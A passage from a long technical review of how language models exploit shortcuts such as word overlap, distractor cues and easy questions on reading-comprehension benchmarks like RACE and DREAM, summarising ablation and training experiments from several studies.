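Consider an idealised program that finds every copied answer and guesses blindly at the rest. With copied shares of 16.3% for DREAM and 13.0% for RACE, it would score

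DREAM: 0.163 × 1 + 0.837 × 1/3 = 44.2%

RACE: 0.130 × 1 + 0.870 × 1/4 = 34.8%.

The sliding window with distance scored 44.6% on DREAM, almost exactly the idealised figure for that test. The plain sliding window scored 32.2% on RACE, a little below the idealised figure for RACE.

The formula can't show whether the sliding window finds the copied answers and guesses at the others, because it is one equation with two unknowns, the accuracy on copied answers and the accuracy on reworded ones. A program that got 60% of the copied answers and 41.6% of the reworded ones would also score 44.6% on DREAM, and so would one that got 44.6% of each. The sliding window is also unlikely to find every copied answer, since distractors can share words with the passage too, as "by Alice" does in the question about the first postage stamp. If it guessed at the reworded answers in RACE, its score of 32.2% would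 mean that it found about 80% of the copied ones.

No published study appears to report accuracy on RACE or DREAM separately for answers copied from the passage and answers that reword it. Such a comparison would settle how high a score word matching can produce. Sorting the questions would be easy, since a computer can check whether each correct answer appears in its passage. For now, the best evidence on DREAM is a count of how often the wrong options match the dialogue better than the correct answer does.

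### How distractors defeat matching

Sun and colleagues gave each option a fuzzy match score, which measures how closely its text resembles the dialogue. For 54.5% of the development questions, at least one distractor scored higher than the correct answer. A program that always chose the highest-scoring option would therefore get at most 45.5% right, and it would lose some of those by choosing a distractor that tied with the correct answer.

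This count also gives an indirect estimate for the reworded answers. Fuzzy match scores normally reach their maximum for an exact copy, so a distractor can tie with a copied answer but cannot beat it. If that holds here, every question with a better-matching distractor has a reworded answer. Assuming that copied answers are as common in the development questions as in DREAM as a whole, these questions make up 54.5/83.7, or 65%, of the questions with reworded answers. In the other 35%, the keyed answer matches the dialogue at least as well as both distractors, which is close to the 33.3% expected if the options were ranked at random. Closeness to the dialogue's wording is therefore almost useless for picking the correct answer in DREAM when that answer is reworded, and a program that relied on it would behave much like the idealised program in the calculation above.

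According to Sun and colleagues, the exam writers' distractors mislead in two main ways, one of which is to attach a detail to the wrong person. In the birthday dialogue, a question about the relationship between the speakers has the distractors "Husband and wife" and "Parent-in-law and son-in-law". Both echo people the speakers mention, but the speakers are friends.

Other distractors are true but don't answer the question. In one dialogue, a boy refuses to clean his shoes because they will only get dirty again, and his mother then says she won't feed him because he will only get hungry again. The question is why she said this. The distractor "Because he had lunch at school" repeats her words almost exactly, while the keyed answer is that she wants to correct a bad habit, a motive nobody in the dialogue mentions.

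Such distractors also caused trouble for the stronger programs. Sun and colleagues found that 73.0% of the questions their three main programs all got wrong had a distractor that matched better than the keyed answer, compared with 54.5% of all questions. Part of this gap may arise because two of the three programs use matching themselves, taking the sliding-window score as an input. Another possible reason is that teachers put their most carefully written distractors on the hardest questions. Experiments that replace ordinary distractors with phrases from the passage can separate these explanations.

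### Accuracy by type of question

A program that depends on matching should do best on the questions that people label as matching. Sun and colleagues compared two programs on the labelled quarter of DREAM's development questions. One is a feature-based classifier, which uses a large set of decision trees to combine hand-designed measurements. These include the sliding-window and distance scores, the position of the last word in the dialogue that also appears in the option, and several estimates of how closely the option's words are related to the dialogue's. The other is their best single fine-tuned language model, a type of neural network called a transformer.

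| Type of question | Feature-based classifier | Fine-tuned transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 68.1% | 57.0% |
| Reasoning (all) | 49.4% | 56.8% |
| – Summary | 47.1% | 73.6% |
| – Logic | 49.7% | 55.0% |
| – Arithmetic | 24.5% | 30.2% |
| – Commonsense | 41.7% | 53.4% |
| Single sentence | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| Multiple sentences | 49.5% | 56.9% |

As expected, the classifier scores almost 19 points higher on matching questions than on reasoning questions. The transformer does equally well on both. Only about 66 of the labelled development questions are matching questions, so the classifier's lead over the transformer on them is about seven questions and could be partly luck. The transformer's lead on the roughly 440 reasoning questions is more reliable.

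The transformer's even scores suggest that it wasn't relying mainly on shared words, but they aren't good evidence of reasoning either. A person who could work out the answers to the reasoning questions would be unlikely to miss 43% of the questions whose answer is in a single sentence, in nearly the same words. The transformer did best on summary questions, which ask what the speakers are discussing or how they know each other. A few typical words, such as "menu" and "waiter", can reveal the topic of a conversation even to a reader who doesn't follow the details.

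Matching also did well on long dialogues. On those with more than about ten turns, the transformer scored 55.7%, the feature-based classifier 57.4%, and an improved sliding window, which needs no training, 56.8%.

The results on RACE are less detailed but similar. Lai and colleagues found that the sliding window did better on questions labelled as word matching than on those labelled as paraphrasing or reasoning. Crowd workers also scored highest on word matching, but the Stanford Attentive Reader did not. Lai and colleagues suggested that it had seen fewer matching questions than reasoning questions in training. They also pointed out that a network that represents words by their meaning gives nearly the same representation to options such as "green", "red", "blue" and "yellow". A program that compares letters can easily tell them apart.

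### Matching by meaning

Researchers can extend the sliding window to reworded answers by replacing identical words with related ones. Sun and colleagues did this with word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words with related meanings. They took the vectors from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. The program averages the vectors of the words in an option, does the same for every run of words of equal length in the dialogue, and records the best similarity:

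*cs* = maxⱼ cos(average vector of the option, average vector of the run starting at word *j*),

where the cosine is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. In the travel question, this can give "By plane" some credit for the word "airport".

Adding this score to the sliding window raised accuracy on the development questions from 46.7% to 51.4%. Both figures include a 1.4-point gain from focusing on the speaker the question mentions. Without any training on DREAM's questions, the full program reached 50.1% on the test set, almost five points above Co-Matching. The feature-based classifier, which uses the same vectors and two further measures of relatedness, reached 52.8%. It scored 6.2 points lower on the development questions when Sun and colleagues removed all three measures.

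Knowing which words go together is therefore worth several points, and a program can have this knowledge without reasoning. But the program has to apply it to the right part of the text. On RACE's high-school questions, when Zou and colleagues averaged similarity of meaning over the whole passage, it did barely better than their measure of similarity of spelling.

### Why scores of 80% need another explanation

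Copied answers are too rare to produce a high score on their own. Even if a program finds all of them, it must also get 76% of the reworded answers right on DREAM, and 77% on RACE, to score 80%. To score 93% on RACE, the level of the best base models in 2026, it must get 92% of them right. In Zou and colleagues' study, three fine-tuned transformers (BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa) averaged 73% on the 800 questions where the matching programs were at chance. The Chinese university students in the main experiment averaged 77.94%, though they were reading quickly because their pay fell the longer they took.

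Such models must have some way of recognising reworded answers. The simplest possibility is that they recognise paraphrases, which is a real language skill but involves no inference. Sun and colleagues, in their later work on Chinese exams, estimated that a reader can answer 56.7% of RACE questions by matching or by knowledge of English alone. A program that got all of these right and guessed at the rest would score

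0.567 + 0.433 × 1/4 = 67.5%.

The crowd workers' labels, which put 35.0% of RACE questions in the two easiest types, give a score of only 51.3%. A program that recognises every paraphrase would still have to get 54% of the remaining questions right, more than twice the chance level, to reach 80%. It would have to get 84% of them right to reach 93%.

A model that gets most of the remaining questions right may well be reasoning, but it may also be using one of the other shortcuts. Word matching, at least, cannot be the main explanation for the high scores.

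### Newer models when the shared words are gone

Some recent tests make word matching harder by design. ReCAM, a benchmark from a 2021 competition, pairs each article with a one-sentence summary that is missing an abstract word. The reader chooses the word from five options, so the chance level is 20%. One article covers Abenomics, the economic policy of Japan's prime minister, and its summary reads "Abenomics: The … and the risks". The options are "chances", "prospective", "security", "objectives" and "threats", and the keyed answer is "objectives".

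In April 2026, Alhazmi and Jiang tested seven language models on ReCAM (*LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected*). Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.83%, Gemma-2-9B 64.76% and GPT-4o 64.40%. With two worked examples, Gemma-2-9B rose to 73.60% and GPT-4o-mini to 72.28%. ELECTRA, a much smaller model fine-tuned on about 3,200 ReCAM questions, scored 85.89%, and 89.95% after they added a component that compares the passage with the question and option in both directions. The best entry in the 2021 ReCAM competition had scored 95.1%.

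Alhazmi and Jiang take the gap as a sign that large language models have trouble with abstract meaning. Several features of the test weaken that conclusion:

- All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results say little about the models of late 2026.
- Two of them, GPT-3.5 Turbo (20.91%) and Vicuna (24.49%), were near chance level, which suggests a problem with the answer format, a single digit from 0 to 4.
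- Another fine-tuned model, RoBERTa, scored only 64.47%, no better than the best untrained ones. Fine-tuning alone is thus no guarantee of a high score.
- "Abenomics: the chances and the risks" would also make a good headline. A model trained on ReCAM can learn which words its summaries tend to use, and this would raise its score without improving its grasp of abstract words.

Alhazmi and Jiang also didn't check how many of the missing words occur in the articles. Their study shows that models of that generation had trouble picking an abstract word, but not whether a lack of shared words was the reason.

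The NoLiMa test isolates the effect of shared words more directly. It modifies a popular long-text test for models, in which researchers hide one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a large amount of irrelevant text, the "haystack", and ask a question about it. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) argued in *NoLiMa* that models can use literal matches to simplify the search, so they wrote needles and questions that have to be connected by meaning. For example, a character called Stuart may mention in the needle that he has been vegan for years, and the question is "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" The reader has to know that brandade is a fish dish and that vegans don't eat fish.

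Small models do badly on NoLiMa, and worse as the text gets longer. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) includes results for two small models, with text length measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Qwen2.5-7B scored 36.7% with 4,000 tokens and 17.2% with 32,000, and Qwen3-4B fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. The needle and the question were equally hard to connect at every length, so the scores must have fallen because the needle was harder to find. A technique that uses the question to adjust how the model represents word positions raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores at those lengths to 56.5% and 29.1%.

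Ranking the lines of a text by similarity to the question has the same weakness as the sliding window, even when the ranking uses a neural network built to compare meanings. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) ranked the lines of NoLiMa texts this way in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. For questions like the one about brandade, they had to keep about a fifth of the text to be sure of including the evidence (1,900 characters out of 10,000, and 202,000 out of a million).

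Banerjee and colleagues also tested newer language models on texts of up to a million characters. In one version, they added a second sentence to the text, explaining that brandade is made with salted cod. This restores part of the overlap, because the question now shares the word "Brandade" with a line in the text. They asked the models to cite the lines that supported their answers:

| Model | Cited the line about the vegan | Cited the line about brandade |
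|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11.8% | 6.5% |

The figures also cover a similar question about a lactose-intolerant character and a cappuccino. As one would expect from word matching, o3-mini usually found the line that repeats a word from the question but often missed the one that names the character. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 show the opposite pattern, perhaps because they had learned in training what brandade and cappuccino contain and didn't need the line with the repeated word. The best models found both lines almost every time, so not all language models depend on shared words.

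These results don't carry over directly to RACE, where a high-school passage has about 2,000 characters, a fifth of the shortest text that Banerjee and colleagues used. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning answered only 12% of the questions correctly in the version with two sentences, although NVIDIA measured 87.85% on RACE for its base model. A model can be good at recognising reworded answers in a short passage and still fail to connect two differently worded sentences in a long one.

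## Easy questions in the test and in the training data

Accuracy on RACE or DREAM is an average over all the questions, including those that a shortcut solves. If the test set has many such questions, a model can score well overall while doing poorly on the rest. The number of shortcut-solvable questions in the training set also influences what a fine-tuned model learns.

### Two models with the same average

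Suppose a test has 400 easy questions, which a shortcut solves, and 600 hard ones, which it doesn't. Two models take the test:

| | Easy (400 questions) | Hard (600 questions) | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% (380 right) | 50% (300 right) | 68% (680 right) |
| Model B | 65% (260 right) | 70% (420 right) | 68% (680 right) |

The averages are identical, but Model B is much better at the hard questions the test is meant to focus on. A different mix of easy and hard questions would change the ranking. Model A would lead 86% to 66% with 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, but Model B would lead 69% to 59% if those numbers were reversed.

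ReClor is a benchmark of questions from business and law school admission tests. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) classed 440 of its 1,000 test questions as easy because at least one of five models chose the right option in all four of its training runs without seeing the passage or the question. They classed the other 560 as hard. XLNet, fine-tuned on RACE and then on ReClor, scored 62.4% on the whole test, and a group of graduate students scored 63.0%. But XLNet answered 77.7% of the easy questions and 50.4% of the hard ones correctly, while the students answered 57.1% and 67.2% correctly.

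Some of XLNet's lead on the easy questions comes from how they were selected, since one of the five models used to select them was a smaller version of XLNet. The ten students answered only 100 questions in total, so the difference between their scores on the easy and hard questions could be due to chance, though their 17-point lead over XLNet on the hard questions is less likely to be.

### Sorting questions into easy and hard

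Most benchmarks don't label their questions as easy or hard. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) used two simple rules to sort the questions of 12 benchmarks automatically. Five of the benchmarks, including SQuAD and NewsQA, ask for a span of the text, and two, including NarrativeQA, ask for a free-form answer. The other five are multiple-choice: MCTest, RACE, MCScript, and the Easy and Challenge parts of ARC, a collection of school science questions. The team trained the Gated-Attention Reader on the multiple-choice benchmarks and BiDAF, a neural network that selects a span, on the others.

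The first rule is to cut the question down to its first few words. One SQuAD question asks when hackers got into the Sony Pictures e-mail system. If the passage contains only one date, the word "When" is enough to find the answer. The second rule is to find the sentence that shares the most words with the question and check whether it contains the answer. Since the correct option in a multiple-choice test often doesn't appear in the passage, Sugawara and colleagues used the span of the passage that most resembled it.

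They called a question hard if the program got no credit when it saw only the first two words and the answer was outside the most similar sentence. All other questions were easy. The multiple-choice results were:

| Benchmark | Chance level | First word of the question only | Whole question | Hard questions | Share of questions that are hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 25.0% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 4.3% | 62.4% |
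| RACE | 25.0% | 36.4% | 42.7% | 23.5% | 58.8% |
| MCScript | 50.0% | 70.9% | 75.5% | 28.7% | 27.1% |
| ARC Easy | 25.0% | 35.3% | 43.9% | 20.6% | 53.9% |
| ARC Challenge | 25.0% | 28.6% | 30.1% | 15.6% | 66.4% |

The fourth and fifth columns give the scores with the whole question, on the full test and on its hard part. Scores were also lower on the hard part of most of the other benchmarks. On SQuAD, BiDAF matched the correct answer exactly on 67.9% of all questions but only 38.7% of the hard ones. Sugawara and colleagues concluded that the field might be overestimating its progress.

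### Why part of the fall is built in

All five scores on the hard questions are below chance because the hard subset excludes every question that the program had answered correctly from two words. If the rest of the question rarely changes its choice, the program will get most of the remaining questions wrong again. A program that ignored the question would score 0% on its own hard subset. On MCTest the Gated-Attention Reader did no better with the whole question than with the first word, so its 4.3% mostly reflects how the team sorted the questions.

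On RACE the program got 37.7% of the questions right from two words and 62.3% wrong. The hard subset contains 58.8% of the questions, so the first rule removed 37.7% and the second only another 3.5%. The fall from 42.7% to 23.5% is therefore weak evidence of how much harder these questions are for another program, and weaker evidence still for a person.

The scores on shortened questions are better evidence. Given the passage, the options and one word of the question, the program scored only 6.3 points lower than with the whole question. It evidently earned most of its points above chance without knowing what the question was. Sugawara and colleagues suggested that the correct option's words occur more often in the passage than the distractors' words do, but the program may also have learned cues in the options themselves. According to *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts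 in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022), a 2020 study found that BERT, a stronger pretrained model, could also answer questions without most of their words.

The second rule separated easy questions from hard ones on SQuAD but not on RACE. BiDAF gave an exactly correct answer to 71.4% of SQuAD questions when the answer was in the sentence most similar to the question and to 56.6% when it wasn't. On RACE, the Gated-Attention Reader scored 40.8% when the answer was in that sentence and 43.3% when it wasn't.

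### What the hard questions require

To check whether the hard questions were more demanding, Sugawara and colleagues annotated 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each benchmark, without knowing which subset a question came from. They labelled each valid question with one main skill and recorded separately whether answering it required several sentences.

| Skill | RACE, easy | RACE, hard | MCTest, easy | MCTest, hard |
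|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching | 17.2% | 6.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 13.8% | 6.7% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| General knowledge | 34.5% | 43.3% | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Grasp of the whole text or the author's role | 31.0% | 33.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Mathematics or logic | 3.4% | 10.0% | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Several sentences (any skill) | 58.6% | 76.7% | 46.7% | 73.3% |

Hard questions needed several sentences more often than easy ones in 10 of the 12 benchmarks. Most of the other differences are small. The gap in word matching on RACE is three questions, with 30 questions in each column. Almost half of MCTest's hard questions needed only word matching, so "hard" here means hard for one program. The Gated-Attention Reader's scores also showed no clear relation to the skill labels, whereas BiDAF did better on word matching and worse on questions that needed knowledge.

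In the seven benchmarks with span or free-form answers, hardly any questions needed mathematics, logic or a grasp of the whole text, whereas 34% of the easy questions and 43% of the hard ones in RACE did. It is difficult to ask about the author's purpose or the best title if the answer has to be a phrase from the passage. This supports part of the original argument for RACE, that exam writers can test more skills when they are free to word the answers, though a program may not need those skills to answer correctly.

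Sugawara and colleagues advised against deleting the easy questions to make a better test, because selecting questions this way could introduce new biases.

### Training on questions with a shortcut

Easy questions also affect what a fine-tuned model learns, because the training questions usually come from the same source as the test. Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, a different team from the one behind RACE, tested this in a controlled experiment. They made two versions of thousands of SQuAD items, one with a shortcut and one that required the program to recognise a paraphrase. They produced the paraphrases by machine translation from English into German, then Chinese, then back into English. There were two sets of paired items:

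- **Question-word matching (7,072 pairs).** A passage says that Luther entered university in 1501 and received his master's degree in 1506, and the question is when he graduated. The harder version keeps both dates, so the program has to connect graduating with receiving a degree. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence with 1501, and a program that simply looks for a date will find the right one.
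- **Simple matching (8,514 pairs).** The question is why certain defections occur. In the harder version, the passage explains what causes "these errors". The shortcut version adds a sentence with the question's own words, "defections occur", and the same answer.

The team checked 80 questions by hand and found 76 answerable. The shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 shortcut versions, and 30 of the 36 answerable harder versions required recognizing the paraphrase.

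They then trained BiDAF and BERT on ten mixtures, with the share of shortcut versions rising from 0% to 90%, and tested them on each version separately. The scores are F1, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. On the harder versions of the question-word items, BiDAF scored 69% when trained without shortcuts, just over 60% with 10% shortcuts, and 55% with 90% shortcuts. With 90% shortcuts, it still scored about 85% on the shortcut versions. BERT's scores were higher overall but also fell on the harder versions. With more than 70% shortcuts, BiDAF no longer connected Luther's degree with graduating and used only the word "when".

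The total number of training questions stayed the same, so raising the shortcut share to 90% also cut the number of harder questions from 6,306 to about 630. Some of the fall may be due to having fewer harder questions to learn from, and the experiment doesn't separate this from any harm done by the shortcuts.

Guessing may also account for much of a 55% score, since a program that picks one of two dates at random is right half the time. Lai, Zhang and colleagues noticed that even models trained without shortcuts did better on the shortcut versions, probably because of such guesses. They then replaced the names, dates and places in the harder versions with random ones, so that the answer to a "who" question might be "America". With this change, models trained without shortcuts did about equally well on both versions, and the gap again widened as the share of shortcut questions in the training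 data rose.

### Why models learn the shortcut first

Lai, Zhang and colleagues compared how hard the two versions are to learn by training BERT on 1,000 questions of one version at a time. On the question-word items, BERT reached 90% on its training questions after 250 steps with the shortcut version and 350 with the harder one. They also blocked part of BERT's last layer, which limits how much information reaches the final prediction. BERT needed 96 of the layer's 768 units to reach 91% on the shortcut version, and 384 on the harder one.

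When models were trained on a mix of shortcut and harder questions, their scores on the shortcut versions rose quickly in the first few hundred steps, and the gap between the shortcut and harder versions widened. With 10% shortcuts, BiDAF's gap on the question-word items peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the model improved on the harder questions. With 90% shortcuts, its score on the harder questions barely changed over the next 800 steps.

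Their explanation is that training changes a model in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the average error fastest. If 90% of the questions have a shortcut, learning it removes most of the error. The few questions the model still gets wrong then contribute too little to the average error to push it towards a more complicated method. The learning curves fit this explanation but don't prove it.

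### From synthetic questions to RACE and DREAM

These results are only indirect evidence about RACE and DREAM, because Lai, Zhang and colleagues used synthetic questions whose answers were spans of the passage. Matching the question word works only if the passage contains one candidate of the right type, and exam writers usually include several. For example, DREAM's question about the man's birthday has three dates as options. The share of shortcut questions in RACE and DREAM may also be far below 90%. Crowd workers labelled 15.8% of RACE questions as word matching, and DREAM's annotators put 11.7% in their matching category, though cues in the options could provide more shortcuts. The experiment also didn't test inference, since its harder skill was recognising a paraphrase.

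Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) ran a more direct test in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, training BERT on sets of 4,000 RACE questions. One shortcut was to choose the option with the largest share of its words in the passage or question. When this shortcut worked on every training question, BERT did much better on test questions the shortcut solved than on the others. The two scores became equal only when the shortcut failed on 90% of the training questions. For another shortcut, based on the word in the options most strongly linked to correct answers ("and"), the figure was 80%.

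These percentages are less extreme than they look. With four options, a cue that carries no information still points to the correct answer 25% of the time, so it would fail on 75% of questions. The sliding window, a similar kind of matching, gets 32.2% of RACE questions right, so it fails on about 68%. If the shortcut in this experiment works about as often, RACE has too few counterexamples to stop a model like BERT from favouring overlap. The effect may be weaker with RACE's full training set, and Shinoda and colleagues didn't test DREAM.

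Shinoda and colleagues also found that when both shortcuts worked on every training question, BERT and RoBERTa relied more on word overlap early in training and more on the word "and" by the end, so the order of learning is less simple than "easiest first". They suggest that transformers may be able to compare words from the start, but need hundreds of steps to learn a statistical pattern specific to one dataset.

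Results on ReClor provide some evidence that models learn more than shortcuts from RACE's training questions. Yu and colleagues found that training the large version of RoBERTa on RACE before ReClor raised its score on ReClor's easy questions from 75.5% to 78.9%, and on the hard ones from 40.0% to 54.3%. If the model had learned from RACE only to exploit cues in the options, most of the gain should have been on the easy questions.

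Experiments with larger models also cast doubt on the idea that easy training questions limit a model's performance. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024), which used questions ranging from third-grade science to college level, models with up to 70 billion parameters often did as well on hard questions after training on easy ones as after training on hard ones. But "easy" there mostly meant easy for people, and a third-grade question need not have a shortcut. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), by contrast, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did best overall after training on easy and hard problems together, and did worse when it had to generalise from either kind to the other.

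### Models that never train on the benchmark

NVIDIA tested language models on RACE in 2026 by prompting them, without fine-tuning them on the benchmark. The mix of easy and hard questions in RACE's training set therefore can't have affected these models in the way Lai, Zhang and colleagues describe, unless their general training included similar questions, as Nemotron 3 Super's did. The models could still have learned shortcuts from their general training.

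*Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (2025) gives a medical example. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model classified patients' drug use from clinical notes, with no worked examples in the prompt. It wrongly inferred drug use in 66.2% of cases where the note recorded alcohol use and in 28.8% where it recorded none. Adding three worked examples reduced these rates to 48.3% and 11.7%, but the gap between them stayed about the same.

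The most recent evidence comes from *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026), which tested eight language models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. In MNLI, a popular benchmark for this task, negative words such as "not" and "never" often give away a contradiction. The researchers built 316 new items on sentences from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which the models can't have seen; 168 imitate MNLI's style and 148 avoid its best-known cues.

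Deleting every noun makes many such items difficult or impossible for a person, but the models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style items, compared with 37–57% on the items without the cues. The advantage reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not". The seven models tested on this version kept 42–59% on the MNLI-style items and 62–74% on the others. Prompted models can thus exploit the habits of a benchmark's writers without being fine-tuned on it.

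With the sentences intact, however, all eight models correctly answered 93–98% of the items without the cues, so they could evidently draw the inference without depending on the shortcut. A prompted model might likewise use shortcuts on RACE's easy questions and still be able to answer the hard ones, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested pairs of sentences, not passages with options. The hypotheses without the cues were also longer, and a single volunteer checked most of the items, so the size of the gap is uncertain, though it appeared in every model.

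## Whether multi-sentence questions need more than one sentence

One set of annotators judged that 75.3% of RACE questions and 88.0% of DREAM questions need more than one sentence of the text to answer. Researchers have checked such judgements by deleting or scrambling parts of the text and counting how many questions a model still answers correctly.

### Removing what a skill depends on

Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, ran the broadest check, on ten benchmarks. Three of the four researchers had earlier sorted questions into easy and hard. This time they listed 12 reading and reasoning skills and paired each with an ablation, an alteration that removes the information the skill depends on. Four of the 12 concern how much connected text a question needs:

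- **Following the links between sentences:** shuffle the order of the sentences.
- **Grasping the grammar of a sentence:** shuffle the words inside each sentence.
- **Recognising word order in general:** shuffle all the words in the passage.
- **Reading beyond the obvious place:** keep only the sentences that share the most words with the question, and delete the rest.

Let *x* be an item (passage, question and any options), *y* its correct answer, *f* the model, and *σ* the alteration that removes what a skill depends on. The item is solvable without the skill if

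*f*(*x*) = *y* and *f*(*σ*(*x*)) = *y*.

One model that meets both conditions is enough to show that a question does not require the skill. If a model gets *x* right and *σ*(*x*) wrong, that model needed the missing information, but another might not. If the model gets *x* wrong, the test gives no information about the question, so the method works only with a model that is reasonably good at the benchmark. The definition also counts lucky guesses, and a model that guesses on every altered RACE item still gets about a quarter of them right.

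### Results across benchmarks

Sugawara's team fine-tuned BERT-large on each benchmark's training questions and then altered the development questions. These are its accuracies on four of the multiple-choice benchmarks, in per cent:

| Benchmark | Intact | Sentences shuffled | Words shuffled within sentences | All words shuffled | Most similar sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 68.8 | 66.8 | 59.7 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
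| MCTest | 87.8 | 82.5 | 70.6 | 47.2 | 50.3 |
| MultiRC | 78.0 | 75.6 | 71.4 | 64.3 | 67.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 52.7 | 50.3 | 46.4 | 47.4 | 43.6 |

SWAG's passages are only one sentence long. Every question in MultiRC is meant to require several sentences. A MultiRC question can have more than one correct option, so each option is scored as true or false, which puts chance accuracy at 50%.

After correction for guessing, BERT scored 58% on RACE with the passages intact, 56% with the sentences in random order, 46% with the words shuffled inside sentences, and 36% with either all the words shuffled or only the sentences most similar to the question left. Deleting every pronoun lowered its uncorrected accuracy by half a point, to 68.3%. On the EMBRACE scale, working out what a pronoun refers to counts as an inference, but BERT evidently didn't need most of the pronouns.

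Scores fell further on the benchmarks where the answer is a span of the text. These figures are F1 scores:

| Benchmark | Intact | Sentences shuffled | Words shuffled within sentences | All words shuffled | Most similar sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 91.5 | 90.3 | 62.1 | 35.9 | 68.5 |
| CoQA | 77.4 | 72.2 | 53.0 | 29.8 | 32.6 |
| DuoRC | 58.4 | 56.1 | 35.9 | 25.4 | 35.8 |
| HotpotQA | 63.6 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 23.6 | 16.9 |

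The team shuffled these texts in chunks as long as the answer to keep the answer intact. Shuffling all the words lowered scores by an average of 55.6% of their original value on the span benchmarks, but by only 21.3% on the multiple-choice ones. Part of the difference comes from the format, since a blind guess is often right with four options but almost never when the answer is a span.

### What one sentence contributes on RACE

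The score of 52.1% with only the most similar sentences looks hard to square with the labels. Suppose that 75.3% of RACE questions do need several sentences. A reader who sees one sentence, answers all the other questions correctly and guesses blindly at these would score

0.247 + 0.753 × 1/4 = 43.5%.

BERT did almost nine points better, but the labels could still be right. BERT scored 41.0% without the passage, well above chance, so it had clues from outside the passage. If it did equally well without the passage on the multi-sentence questions, the same calculation gives 55.6%, which is more than it scored with the passage.

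Giving BERT the whole passage raises its score by 27.8 points, from 41.0 to 68.8. The most similar sentences account for 11.1 of those points, or 40%, and the remaining 60% depends on text elsewhere in the passage. Many of the questions behind that 60% may still need only one sentence, but not the one that most resembles the question. For example, "What can we learn about Chris Ulmer?" has almost no words that could point to the right place.

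The 40% may also include some questions that BERT answered from two sentences. The team's deletions left 39 of the 327 tokens in an average RACE passage. That is more than twice the length of an average sentence (about 17 tokens), either because long sentences share more words with the question or because several sentences tied.

### Training on scrambled passages

Si, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, damaged the training questions instead, by shuffling all the words in every passage. They fine-tuned BERT-large on the result and tested it on the original questions. A person could learn little about answering questions from the shuffled text. For example, one DREAM dialogue about whether to give up a dancing class became a string beginning "making not class. definitely If stick any dancing".

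| Benchmark | Training questions | Trained normally | Trained on shuffled passages | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCScript | 9,731 | 87.7% | 86.5% | 97% |
| RACE-H | 62,445 | 64.7% | 56.6% | 80% |
| RACE-M | 25,421 | 75.6% | 63.2% | 75% |
| MCTest (larger set) | 1,200 | 69.3% | 50.8% | 58% |
| DREAM | 6,116 | 62.8% | 46.8% | 46% |

Si and colleagues concluded that BERT does not need correct grammar to solve these tests. This claim is stronger than their experiment supports, because the test passages were in normal English and BERT had learned about word order in pretraining. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) reports that even models pretrained on scrambled text can retain information about word order. Si and colleagues' experiment does show that BERT can get most of its gains from RACE's training questions from the words alone,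 without the sentences they formed.

Accuracy fell by 16 points on DREAM but only 8 on RACE-H when the passages were shuffled. Much of the difference has little to do with reading, because BERT trained without any passages already scored 51.5% on RACE-H but only 41.9% on DREAM. Shuffled passages raised those scores by about five points on both benchmarks, while intact passages raised them by 13 points on RACE-H and 21 on DREAM. DREAM therefore depends more on its passages, so shuffling them lowers accuracy more.

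Shuffling the words may also lower accuracy more on dialogue than on prose, because it separates the markers for the man and the woman from what each of them said. Without knowing who said what, a reader cannot rule out distractors that attach a detail to the wrong person.

The loss from shuffling on DREAM probably overstates how much its questions depend on word order. When Si and colleagues shuffled the words of the training questions and left the dialogues alone, BERT scored 50.5%, compared with 62.2% when they deleted the questions altogether. A shuffled question contains at least as much information as no question, so the 12 points must have been lost because the shuffled text disrupted training. DREAM has a tenth as many training questions as RACE-H, which may have made it more vulnerable, but on the even smaller MCTest sets, shuffling the questions did not lower scores more than deleting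 them.

### Whether a scrambled text still carries its meaning

One objection to all the shuffling experiments is that shuffled words can still carry enough meaning for a legitimate inference. If a reader can work out the original sentence from its words, a correct answer is not evidence of a shortcut.

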